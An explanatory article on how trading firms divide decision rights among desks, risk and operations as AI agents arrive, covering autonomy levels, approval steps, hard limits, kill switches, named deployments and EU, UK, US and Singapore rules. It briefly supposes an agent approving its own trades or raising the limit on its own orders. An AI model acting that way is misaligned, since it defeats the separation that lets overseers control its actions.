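# Who decides on a trading floor when AI agents are introduced: the authority of desks, risk and operations

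## What is a decision right on a trading floor, and who holds each one?

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, or to approve or stop it. Trading firms divide these rights among three functions. The trading desk prices, takes and hedges positions in a market, for clients or for the firm. The risk function, which is independent of the desk, sets limits on the desk's positions and losses and monitors both. Operations books, confirms, reconciles and settles trades and releases payments. Banks, brokers, asset managers, hedge funds and proprietary traders (firms that trade only their own money) all have some version of this division, although in a small firm a few people may cover all three functions.

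An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as data feeds, order systems or payment systems. Agents can now carry out steps in the work of desks, risk and operations, so a firm that introduces them must decide which analyses, recommendations and actions to delegate and which decisions to leave with named people.

### One bond trade, three functions

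Suppose a pension fund wants to sell EUR 25 million face value of a company's bond and asks a bank for a price. (The figures are hypothetical but of an ordinary size.) A trader on the bank's credit desk looks at recent prices, what the desk already owns and how easily it could resell the bond, then bids 99.40 per cent of face value. The client accepts. The bank now owes EUR 24.85 million plus accrued interest and owns a bond that loses value when interest rates rise.

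The size of that loss depends on the bond's modified duration, the percentage fall in its price when its yield rises by one percentage point. With a duration of 4.5, a rise of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) costs the bank

EUR 24.85 million × 4.5 × 0.0001 ≈ EUR 11,180.

The trader offsets this by selling futures on German government bonds. If selling one contract earns about EUR 50 from the same rise in yields, the trader needs to sell 11,180 ÷ 50, or about 224 contracts. The futures protect the bank against a general move in interest rates, but not against a fall in the bond's price because the company's credit has weakened.

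The risk function monitors that leftover exposure. It allows the desk to hold at most EUR 100 million of this issuer's bonds. The desk already owns EUR 72 million, and the purchase would take it to EUR 97 million, just inside the limit. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable before the trader commits the bank to the trade.

Operations staff then record the trade in the bank's books, agree its terms with the client (confirmation), exchange the cash for the bond (settlement) and check the bank's records against those of outside parties such as its custodian (reconciliation). The other functions depend on this work, even though it looks clerical. If someone books the purchase as EUR 2.5 million, the risk function sees a position of EUR 74.5 million and has no reason to worry.

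### Why firms keep the functions apart

Segregation of duties is the rule that one person or system may not both start a transaction and approve, record or settle it. A trader who kept the books could hide a loss in them, and one who released payments could send money to his own account. The rule also catches honest mistakes, because a second person checks the trade against different records. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies a version of the rule to firms that trade by algorithm, whose governance should separate tasks so that the firm depends less on any single person or unit.

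The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes these roles more broadly in its Three Lines Model. People in first-line roles deliver products and services to clients and manage the risks involved. People in second-line roles provide expertise on risk, monitor it and challenge how it is managed. Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board and takes no part in management's decisions, which allows it to assess them.

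The IIA places both "front of house" and "back office" activities in the first line, so the desk and operations share a line, and the three lines do not correspond to desk, risk and operations. The model therefore justifies the risk function's independence from the trader, but it does not specifically justify keeping the trader out of settlement. A firm has to rely on segregation of duties for that.

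The lines describe roles, and the IIA accepts that a team or an individual may hold roles in both the first and the second. But financial regulators require a clear division between the two, as the Chartered IIA's guide to the model, *Explained*, points out. Even in financial firms, the IIA regards second-line staff as part of management, never fully independent of it, and first-line managers stay responsible for managing risk. So if the risk manager agrees to the EUR 97 million position, the trader is still responsible for it.

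### The four steps of a decision

Two economists supplied a more general account of why organisations separate these jobs. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decision process into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone generates a proposal for using resources or structuring a contract;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to go ahead with;
- implementation, the carrying out of ratified decisions;
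- monitoring, in which someone measures how the decision-makers performed and applies the rewards.

They grouped initiation and implementation together as "decision management", because organisations typically give both to the same people. They called ratification and monitoring "decision control". In the bond trade, the trader manages the decision to buy by proposing a price and then dealing at it, while the risk function controls that decision.

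The case for separating management from control starts with who bears the losses. Fama and Jensen call the people who receive whatever is left after a firm has made its promised payments the residual claimants; in a listed bank these are the shareholders. A trader may earn a bonus in a good year, while the shareholders bear most of the loss in a bad one, so he is more likely than they would be to take a risk that suits him and not them. But he also knows this client, this bond and this morning's market, and such knowledge, which Fama and Jensen call specific information, is hard to pass on. The firm therefore does better to let him propose and act, and to limit the damage he can do by giving somebody else the right to ratify and monitor. Their separation only requires that nobody have exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision, so a person can manage some decisions and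 control others.

Fama and Jensen also explain when a firm can do without splitting the steps of a decision among different people. Where one or a few people hold the relevant knowledge, splitting the steps is expensive, and the firm can instead restrict ownership to those who decide, as proprietorships and partnerships do. Three partners who trade their own capital can reasonably approve their own trades, because the losses are theirs. An AI agent owns no share of any firm, so the exception cannot cover the agent, though it might cover a partner who runs one with his own money. Whether software has anything like the self-interest that worried Fama and Jensen is a separate question that bears on who should hold authority in future.

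As evidence, Fama and Jensen compared large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, and found similar devices in each: hierarchies in which senior people ratify and monitor what junior people propose, colleagues who monitor one another, and a board at the top. They also saw the pattern in auditors' advice that an employee who handles billing should not receive or record customers' payments, which is an example of segregation of duties. The comparison is good evidence that the separation is common and has a purpose. But a bank cannot use it to work out how much separation a particular desk needs, because the paper does not measure the losses avoided, and Fama and Jensen themselves say that the checks have costs.

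An AI agent's work is usually described as analysis, recommendation or execution, terms that only partly match the four steps. A recommendation belongs to initiation because it puts a proposal in front of someone, and execution is implementation. Analysis has no step of its own because people need it at every step. The trader analyses the market to bid, and the risk manager analyses the desk's exposure to say yes or no. A firm that decides to "let the agent do the analysis" therefore still has to specify whose decision the analysis will inform. If one agent supplies both the trader's price and the risk manager's estimate of exposure, two people still sign, but an error in the agent's data can mislead both.

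Trading firms ratify most trades in advance, because nobody has time to put each one before a committee. They do this by giving the trader a mandate, a written statement of the instruments, sizes, venues, purposes and times he is allowed. Within the mandate, he proposes and acts alone. Someone else steps in only when a trade comes near its limits, as the bond purchase does. When a firm lets an agent trade without approval of each order, it is also ratifying trades in advance, and the quality of that ratification depends on how well somebody wrote the mandate.

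### Algorithms that execute and agents that decide

Computers already send many of the orders on trading floors. An execution algorithm chooses how to carry out an order after someone else has decided that the bank should trade. The trader might instruct one to sell the 224 futures over the day at close to the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by size. The algorithm splits the order to follow the market's expected volume. For example, if it forecasts that a tenth of the day's trading will happen in the next half hour, it sells about 22 contracts in that time.

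Software that chooses trades is not new either, so the ability to choose them cannot by itself make an AI agent new. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms. A fund that buys whichever shares a formula ranks highest uses an investment decision algorithm.

Singh (2026), in *The Agentic ETF*, argues that agentic trading differs from earlier automation because people delegate judgement to the software. He defines it as trading in which software reads varied information, forms a view about what to trade and why, revises that view as conditions change, and executes without a person approving each trade. The software uses execution algorithms as tools. Singh works for Scalar Field, a company that sells a platform for such agents, so his market forecasts call for some caution, but the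 distinction does not depend on them. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, make much the same distinction between a system that runs a predetermined strategy on fixed rules and one that adapts its strategy while pursuing objectives set by human managers. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, instead stresses that agents have a wider scope than earlier systems, which automated single tasks such as prediction, because agents can take part in the whole sequence from gathering information to acting and checking the result.

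For decision rights, the practical difference between a fixed rule and an agent is what a person can approve in advance. A risk manager can read a fixed rule and test it on past data, and the same rule will run tomorrow. She can approve an agent's goal, tools and mandate, but not its reasoning for a given trade, which does not exist until the agent produces it. Singh concedes that the ways a language model can fail are harder to list in advance than those of a deterministic algorithm.

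The boundary is blurred in practice. An agent might choose only the settings of an execution algorithm, such as how fast to sell, but that is still a decision about the trade. Under EU supervisory guidance published by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, a machine-learning strategy can count as algorithmic trading even if it only influences such settings and sends no orders.

### A scale of autonomy

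Firms need a way to specify how much an agent may do alone. Engineers worked on this problem well before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. A desk can make these two decisions separately. It might, for example, fully automate price collection but automate very little of the decision to bid. The 2000 paper also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it.

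The scale that best fits AI agents is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the futures hedge.

| Level | Role of the user | The futures hedge at this level |
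|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The trader asks for the bond's rate sensitivity, then chooses and sends the hedge herself |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares planning and execution, and can take over at any time | The agent drafts a hedge; the trader changes the contract and sends some of the orders |
| 3 | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent plans and runs the hedge, and asks the trader how much rate risk she wants to keep |
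| 4 | Approver: responds only to blockers and to actions marked as consequential | The agent hedges alone but must stop for approval above 200 contracts |
| 5 | Observer: can read logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent hedges every trade; nobody need be watching |

An agent that only provides information belongs at level 1. At level 4, the firm relies on approval steps, where a person must accept a proposed action before it happens. The hedge of 224 contracts would require this approval.

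Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its designers make it wait for instructions, and a limited one can work at level 5 on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. A firm can restrict either one. For example, an agent that compares settlement records all night but cannot change them has high autonomy and little agency, while one that can send orders to six exchanges but must wait for a person to approve each one has high agency and little autonomy.

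The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and works only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. A policy that allows "consultant-level agents" could therefore permit either an agent that waits to be called on or one that leads.

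The scale poses a harder problem for trading firms because it describes an agent's relation to one user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request. If a trader launches the hedging agent and then approves its orders, the agent is at level 4 and has a person overseeing it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, though, the trader has both initiated and ratified the decision, so the two steps are not separated. A firm therefore has to state which function the approver belongs to as well as the agent's level.

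### Hard limits, soft limits and kill switches

A bank can hold an agent or a trader to a mandate by requiring a person's approval or by using automatic controls. A hard limit blocks an action, and the person or agent acting cannot override it. A soft limit triggers a warning or a pause, and an authorised person can override it. Suppose the bank in the example also has a soft limit of EUR 90 million on the issuer, below its hard limit of EUR 100 million. The purchase would take the desk to EUR 97 million, so the system pauses the trade until a risk manager accepts or refuses it. If the client had offered EUR 30 million of the bond, the total would have been EUR 102 million. The system would then have blocked the trade, and no one involved in the trade could have overridden the block.

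A hard limit is still a decision by the risk function, which chose the figure and can change it through its own procedure, on another day when no client is waiting on the phone. Both kinds of limit can work as pre-trade controls, which automatically check an order's price, size or resulting exposure before the order reaches the market.

A kill switch immediately cancels all open orders and blocks further ones. It does not undo trades. If someone uses it when the bank has sold 140 of its 224 futures, the remaining 84 contracts' worth of interest rate risk stays unhedged, and each basis point rise in yields costs the bank about EUR 4,200. A kill switch differs somewhat from the off-switch in Feng and colleagues' level 5, which shuts down the agent. Orders that the agent has already placed on an exchange may still be filled after the agent stops, unless the off-switch also cancels them.

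### Who decides what in the bond trade

The table lists the decisions in order and shows who usually holds each one at a large bank, though titles and details differ from firm to firm. The last column uses Fama and Jensen's steps.

| Decision | Present holder | Step |
|---|---|---|
| How much of one issuer's debt the desk may hold | Risk function, within the board's appetite for risk | Ratification, in advance |
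| Whether to bid for the bond, and at what price | Credit trader, within the mandate | Initiation |
| Whether the position may pass the EUR 90 million soft limit | Risk manager | Ratification |
| When to send the bid and commit the bank | Credit trader | Implementation |
| Whether to hedge, with which future and how many contracts | Credit trader | Initiation |
| Whether the futures order may reach the exchange | Automatic pre-trade control, at thresholds that the risk function approved | Ratification, in advance |
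| How to split and time the futures order | Execution algorithm that the trader selects and watches | Implementation |
| Whether to use the kill switch | Trader, head of desk or risk function | Monitoring |
| How to record the trade in the bank's books | Operations, from the trader's details | Monitoring (the record that others check) |
| Whether the client's terms match the bank's | Operations | Monitoring |
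| Whether to release the cash against the bond | One operations employee prepares the payment, another approves it | Implementation and ratification |
| Whether the bank's records agree with the custodian's | Operations | Monitoring |
| Whether the position and its hedge remain acceptable | Risk function | Monitoring |

Apart from the shared kill switch, the trader's decisions all fall under initiation or implementation, and the risk function's fall under ratification or monitoring, much as Fama and Jensen would predict. Operations is harder to classify because it mostly checks what the desk has done but also moves the money. That is why the payment needs two people within operations.

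Software already makes two of these decisions, the pre-trade check and the timing of the futures order, using settings that people choose. If an agent also took over the bid and the choice of hedge, it would do more of the trader's work but take on none of the risk manager's authority. Letting the same agent approve the position above the soft limit would save a risk manager only a few seconds, but the agent would then both initiate and ratify the same purchase.

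## What do trading firms let AI agents do now?

Professional trading firms mostly let AI agents do research, propose trades and process records. In most of the deployments they have described publicly, a person approves either the transaction or the strategy that generates it. None of these firms has described an agent that approves a position for the risk function or releases a payment for operations. Most of the accounts come from the firms themselves or from companies that sell them AI models.

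### How far adoption has gone

The Dutch regulator AFM concluded in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and typically remains subject to approvals and governance that people have designed. Firms more often build AI into a model with a single job, such as forecasting prices or timing orders. Agents cannot simply connect to an exchange, because brokers and trading venues control access to the market.

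The AFM calls its study exploratory and gives no count of firms, so the finding is a supervisor's judgement rather than a measurement. The finding also allows for considerable autonomy, because an automatic pre-trade control is an approval that people have designed, and an agent's order could pass through one without anyone seeing it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, has published a list of the agents that its member firms are exploring. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, gives six types:

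- conversational agents, which answer requests in ordinary language by drawing on several systems;
- software development agents, which write, test and debug code;
- fraud detection and prevention agents, which run routine checks and escalate suspicious cases;
- trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents, which look for market manipulation, insider trading and other prohibited practices;
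- process automation and optimisation agents, which run workflows across several systems and make decisions within set parameters;
- trade execution agents, which analyse market conditions, generate strategies and execute transactions, with varying degrees of human oversight.

Only the last type of agent on FINRA's list trades. FINRA's staff drew up the list after speaking to "numerous" firms about what the industry is "beginning to explore", so it shows that brokers are interested in trade execution agents but not how many use them.

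There is little survey evidence on how much authority firms give to agents. In a 2024 Mercer Investments survey cited by the AFM, 43 per cent of investment managers already used AI to bring alternative and often unstructured data, such as news or satellite images, into their models, which they could do without agents. Hiring figures are more recent but only indirect evidence. PYMNTS's *Bank AI Job Postings Jump 49% as Agents Go to Work* reports that mentions of agent orchestration, or getting several agents to work together, rose by 1,721 per cent in a year in banks' job postings. Such a steep rise probably started from a very low number, and job adverts are evidence of what banks plan rather than what they already let agents do.

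### Research agents

Man Group, a listed hedge fund manager with more than $225 billion in assets, has given one of the more detailed accounts of agents in investment research. Its quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, had begun using a system called AlphaGPT by July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). The system looks for signals, which are measurable patterns that a fund expects to predict returns, such as the past tendency of cheap shares to outperform expensive ones.

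Gary Collier, Man's chief technology officer, described the process on a Bloomberg podcast in July 2026. The Transcript Desk published an edited version as *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. Some agents read academic papers and labelled datasets, propose an idea and write out the economic reason it should work. Other agents write the code, fetch the market data and run a backtest, which applies the idea to past prices. Others then evaluate the results.

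People then take over. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, said developers inspect the code line by line before anyone implements it. The investment committee then decides whether the signal meets the thresholds for live trading. Once the signal is live, monitoring tools compare its performance with the research results.

Like Man's human researchers, AlphaGPT must also state its hypothesis before the backtest and may not change it afterwards, even to reverse a signal that lost money. Otherwise it could keep adjusting an idea until the past data appeared to support it. Even with this rule, if the system tests 1,000 worthless ideas at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, about 50 will pass by luck. Man acknowledges that more testing raises the odds of bogus signals, according to AI Street's summary of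 the firm's post. A system that produces research concepts in minutes instead of days therefore gives the committee more false leads to catch.

AlphaGPT cannot automatically put its own ideas into the market. Human committees vet them first, Collier has said, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*. The committee approves a signal rather than each trade that follows from it, but the agent produces code that people can read and test before it runs. Man uses the agent for research, and what reaches the market is closer to the fixed rules that funds have traded on for decades than to an agent making its own trades.

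Man's figures for AlphaGPT's output are hard to reconcile. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports Fang's 2025 statement that the firm had approved "several dozen" signals for live trading. A year later, Collier thought that "15 or 20 models" had completed the process. Both figures could be right, since a model may combine several signals. Nobody outside the firm has published a count.

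Man also uses agents to help the managers who choose investments themselves. The agents condense company information into a few key questions, which cuts the time for this analysis by 80 per cent, according to Antoine Forterre, the chief financial and operating officer, in FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). Ken Griffin, chief executive of the hedge fund Citadel, claims that agents there do in hours or days what takes workers with doctorates weeks or months, according to Morgan's *Tale of two halves*. Newmoney's *Οι AI agents μπαίνουν στα dealing rooms* (in Greek) reports that early users on bond desks have agents gather information, analyse complex contract terms and summarise headlines before a trade.

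### When analysis becomes a recommendation

Balyasny Asset Management, a hedge fund firm with about 180 investment teams, has agents whose work is closer to trading decisions. OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026) says about 95 per cent of the teams use the firm's AI platform. One agent analyses central bankers' speeches. Another estimates the probability that announced mergers will go through, and revises it as new filings and press releases appear.

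A merger probability is analysis in form, but it can settle a trade. Suppose a bidder offers EUR 50 a share for a company whose shares trade at EUR 47 and would fall to EUR 35 if the deal collapsed. Ignoring costs and the time value of money, buying the shares breaks even when the probability of completion is

(47 − 35) ÷ (50 − 35) = 80 per cent.

If the agent raises its estimate from 78 to 85 per cent, a trader who trusts it buys shares he would have left alone at 78. He still makes the decision, but it depends on one number, which the agent supplied.

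Balyasny's central AI team limits which data and tools each team's agents can reach. OpenAI, which sells Balyasny the underlying models, says in a customer story that the agents' output informs human decisions. The story describes no formal approval step between an agent's estimate and a trade.

Bridgewater, another hedge fund manager, is reportedly stricter. Its dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off on any trade that its system suggests, according to *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business. At D.E. Shaw, according to the same piece, individual desks build their own tools, while a central team enforces prompt logging and policies on which models the desks may use. That arrangement controls how a desk uses AI but does not by itself determine who approves a trade.

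JPMorgan has tested agents on a larger decision, how to divide a portfolio among types of asset. The agents classify the economic climate, for instance as stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), and choose an allocation to suit it. The bank has reported results only from historical data and says the technology should complement human expertise, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*.

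### Execution

Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft have let agents negotiate a real trade in US Treasury securities, which Microsoft holds as part of its cash reserves. Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent the terms the department would accept. The agent negotiated with BNY's agent until they agreed on a price, and people then approved the trade. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* calls it a proof of concept.

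BNY built a control layer that sets what the agents may do and with whom they may deal, and lets both sides confirm that they understand the terms the same way. Within those limits, the agents can negotiate freely. In the bond trade described earlier, the trader both set the price and committed the bank. BNY and Microsoft handed the bargaining to agents but kept the authority to commit, at least for this trade. BNY plans to extend its tests to other negotiated business, including repo (short-term loans secured on securities), foreign-exchange payments and collateral terms.

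Sygnum, a Swiss bank for digital assets, kept even tighter control over execution in a pilot, according to The Paypers' report on the bank's announcement. A client typed an instruction in plain language. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude model planned the steps, examined the smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain) and flagged possible risks. It then presented each transaction to the client, who approved it and signed it with a wallet on their own device. The transactions were real and included transfers, swaps and loans.

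The agent could not skip the client's approval, because it never had the private keys that sign a transaction. This makes approval a hard limit too, which is stronger than an instruction to ask first. The client both started and approved each transaction. That suits someone spending his own money, but a bank's trader would still need a second person to approve. Sygnum does not yet offer the agent to clients and says any launch would depend on regulatory, compliance and security reviews.

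Banks are also building bots to respond faster when clients ask for a foreign-exchange quote, according to Parsons (2026) in *Next-gen FX*. The banks are using Claude and similar models to help build these bots, but the bots themselves may be ordinary programs, so a language model does not necessarily set the price.

People in the industry disagree about how soon agents will do more. Michael Roberts, who runs corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, thinks agents could be trading bonds at Wall Street banks within two years, with experienced professionals still involved to stop them from misbehaving, newmoney reported. Traders interviewed in November 2026 called agentic traders "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). The traders have jobs to protect, and Roberts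 also expects people to stay involved, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

Retail brokers have gone further. Moomoo, a trading platform, made agentic trading available to its customers in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimates that agents could execute about 20 per cent of its volume by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a 19-year-old investor whose agent scans options data, scores possible trades and buys when one meets his criteria. He doesn't approve each trade, but he bears any losses.

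### Risk and valuation

Public accounts of agents in risk work are much rarer. The closest example is FINRA's surveillance agents, which look for misconduct but do not set or enforce limits on a desk's positions.

Derivative valuation adjustments, known as XVAs, show why firms are cautious. These are corrections to a derivative's price for costs such as funding or the chance that the other party will default. In a simplified example, a bank expects a client to owe it EUR 10 million on a swap at the time of any default, puts the chance of default at 2 per cent and expects to lose 60 per cent of what it is owed. The credit adjustment is then

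EUR 10 million × 0.02 × 0.60 = EUR 120,000.

The bank has to estimate the exposure for many future dates and across all its trades with that client. It can't check the estimate against a market price the next day, so an agent could misprice the risk for months before anyone noticed.

Experts at the Risk Live conference thought that agentic AI for derivatives valuation adjustments (XVAs) was still five years away. A notice in WatersTechnology attributes the delay to unresolved questions about validation and accountability. The forecast was informal. It concerns autonomous models, so it does not rule out an agent that gathers the inputs for a person who calculates the adjustment.

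### Post-trade work

Goldman Sachs has worked with Anthropic on agents for trade accounting and for vetting new clients. Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, said in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that conventional software already handles most of this work by fixed rules, and the agents are for the exceptions. If even 1 per cent of 100 million daily transactions don't fit the rules, the bank has a million cases to resolve.

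The agents review documents, extract names and amounts, and make decisions such as whether to ask a client for another document. Argenti called these "micro decisions within boundaries". People oversee the agents, but Goldman has not published which decisions need a person's approval. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Claude is not the system of record. The accounting system remains the official record of what the bank owns and owes.

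Bandyopadhyay also pointed out that software can check many of the outputs. If an agent reads a settlement amount from a document, software can compare it with the ledger. In the earlier example, this would catch an agent that read EUR 2.485 million where the ledger showed EUR 24.85 million. But the comparison would miss the error if the same agent had also made the ledger entry.

Goldman's agents were at an early stage when the bank announced them. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Lets AI Agents Do Accounting and Compliance Work* says the bank was testing them, although its headline suggests they were already doing the work. Man Group is similarly cautious here. Forterre said in June 2026 that it was still exploring agents for operations. But someone at the firm has built a simpler AI system that reads the specifications of complex instruments and enters the details in the firm's reference database.

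According to the AFM, some central securities depositories, the institutions that hold securities and record changes of ownership, have started using AI tools to predict settlement problems. When a problem arises, the tool gives the likely cause and sends the case to the right team to resolve.

### Where firms have drawn the line, and who has checked

| Deployment | Where a person decides | Stage | Who gives the account |
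|---|---|---|---|
| Man Group, AlphaGPT | Investment committee approves signals before live trading | In use | The firm's executives |
| Balyasny, research agents | Investment staff decide what to do with the output | In use | OpenAI, its supplier |
| Bridgewater, suggested trades | Portfolio manager signs off each suggestion | Reportedly in use | A university commentary |
| JPMorgan, asset allocation | No live decisions reported | Historical tests | The bank |
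| BNY and Microsoft, Treasury trade | People approve the negotiated trade | Proof of concept | The companies; Bloomberg reviewed the transcript |
| Sygnum, digital assets | Client approves and signs every transaction | Pilot | The bank |
| Goldman Sachs, trade accounting | People oversee the agents' work | Testing when announced | Executives at the bank and its supplier |

The systems already in use only do research or make suggestions, while those that touch live transactions are trials. Firms have therefore been more willing to let agents propose decisions than approve them. They have also kept control of the most consequential part of carrying out a decision, which is committing the money.

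Only the BNY trade has had anything like an outside check, because Bloomberg's reporters could read what the agents had written to each other. The reporters still could not tell whether the agreed price was good or how carefully the people who approved it had looked. For the other deployments, the public has to trust executives and suppliers, who have good reason to emphasise both how capable their agents are and how firmly people control them. A proprietary trader with a profitable autonomous agent has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the public record may understate how much autonomy some firms give their agents.

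Even inside a firm, it can be unclear who is responsible for an agent. Tushara Fernando, Man's head of data and AI, said on the July podcast that the firm's spending on AI models is increasingly driven by agents more than by people. Man has not yet decided which department owns the workflows those agents run.

Few banks formally evaluate the human-in-the-loop controls they rely on for generative AI, according to a benchmarking exercise summarised by WatersTechnology. The largest global banks and some newer challenger banks use tools to measure whether the controls work, and the others use judgement.

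## Which decisions does regulation already assign to people or firms?

Financial regulation reserves a few decisions about automated trading for people and makes the firm responsible for the rest. None of the rules covered here lets a firm pass that responsibility to software or its supplier. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules with conventional algorithms in mind, and left firms to decide whether a person must approve each order.

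Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls". The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements. The UK kept equivalent rules after it left the EU. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA make the corresponding rules for brokers, and bank regulators publish guidance on models.

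### When a trade counts as algorithmic

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, an approval step does not take a firm's agent outside this definition. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) accepts that a trader may have to authorise orders before they go out, but adds that this "does not negate the fact that a computer algorithm has determined individual parameters".

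The parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. A firm is trading algorithmically if an agent sets even one of them. Suppose an agent calculates that the bank in the earlier example should sell 224 futures, and the trader picks the contract, the price and the moment, then approves the order. The bank is still trading algorithmically because the agent set the quantity. It must test the agent, apply pre-trade controls to the agent's orders, include the agent in an annual self-assessment and be able to cancel any order the agent has sent.

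ESMA excludes algorithms that only inform a trader of an opportunity from the definition of algorithmic trading, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. It also excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process trades afterwards. So an agent that shows the trader that the bond will lose EUR 11,180 per basis point falls outside the definition if he works out the hedge and sends it himself.

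An order is harder to classify when a trader reads the agent's recommendation to sell 224 contracts and types 224 into the order screen. The agent has informed the trader, which suggests an exemption, but ESMA exempts order systems only where a person determines every parameter, and copying a number is a weak form of determining it. The briefing leaves this unresolved, and a cautious firm would treat the order as algorithmic.

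The briefing does not bind firms or national regulators, although regulators will use it in inspections. Under MiFID II's general rules on organisation, ESMA also expects firms that trade without algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders, so a firm gains less than it might expect by staying outside the definition.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the high-risk list, which is reviewed every year, does not include AI-based algorithmic trading. The Act's transparency rules may apply if an agent deals directly with people, for example by discussing a price with a client's staff.

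### Letting an agent trade

RTS 6 requires a human, "a person designated by senior management", to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. In Fama and Jensen's terms, that person ratifies the algorithm's orders in advance. The regulation has a general rule on separating tasks, but it does not require that person to come from the risk function.

It can be hard to tell when an AI agent's approval has lapsed. ESMA treats "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm as a material change. Its examples include changes to decision rules, new instruments or venues, new data feeds or outside providers, and retrained machine-learning components. Firms must approve and record all such changes and retest the algorithm.

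On that definition, a bank probably makes a material change when it moves its hedging agent to its supplier's newest language model, or when an employee adds an instruction to hedge more cautiously before central bank meetings. The agent will trade differently even though no one has touched its code. A firm that gives every trader the right to edit an agent's instructions therefore comes close to giving them the right to deploy it.

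Some agents also keep notes from earlier work and act on them, so their behaviour can change without anyone editing anything. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that no one has tested, but it does not explain how a firm should recognise when this has happened.

UK rules make more named people responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, expects a firm's governing body to approve the governance framework for algorithmic trading and the firm to identify the senior manager responsible for it. These expectations, published in 2018 in supervisory statement SS5/18, also cover trading in unregulated instruments such as spot foreign exchange. Under Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules, anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm holds a certified role. The firm must confirm every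 year that this person is fit and proper for the role, an assessment designed for people.

In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to the end of January 2026. The draft applies to all financial institutions and covers AI agents. Boards and senior management would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters and apply controls in proportion. MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to comply after it issues the final guidelines, so a firm that trades there should check whether that period has begun.

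### Setting limits on the agent's orders

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers in the United States to control which orders reach the market. The SEC explained the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register. Brokers' controls must prevent erroneous orders and orders in securities that the broker or its customer may not trade, and must restrict access to trading systems to "authorized persons". The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

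Those words give control to a firm, and the rule does not require a person to look at each order. Modern markets move too fast for anyone to do that, so brokers automate the checks. But a broker cannot let someone else set the limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some firms failed to keep direct and exclusive control because they let an alternative trading system, a type of private trading venue, set financial thresholds on its own.

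A broker that let a software supplier's agent choose its thresholds would be in much the same position. An agent that the broker runs itself is different because the broker still controls it, and the phrase "direct and exclusive control" does not forbid such an agent from proposing a limit. But if the agent could also raise the limit that applies to its own orders, the broker would struggle to argue that the limit constrained the agent.

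The EU rules are more specific. Firms must apply five kinds of pre-trade control to their algorithmic orders:

- price collars, which stop orders too far from the market price;
- maximum order values;
- maximum order volumes;
- limits on the number of messages sent to a venue;
- throttles on repeated execution, which stop a strategy after it has run a set number of times.

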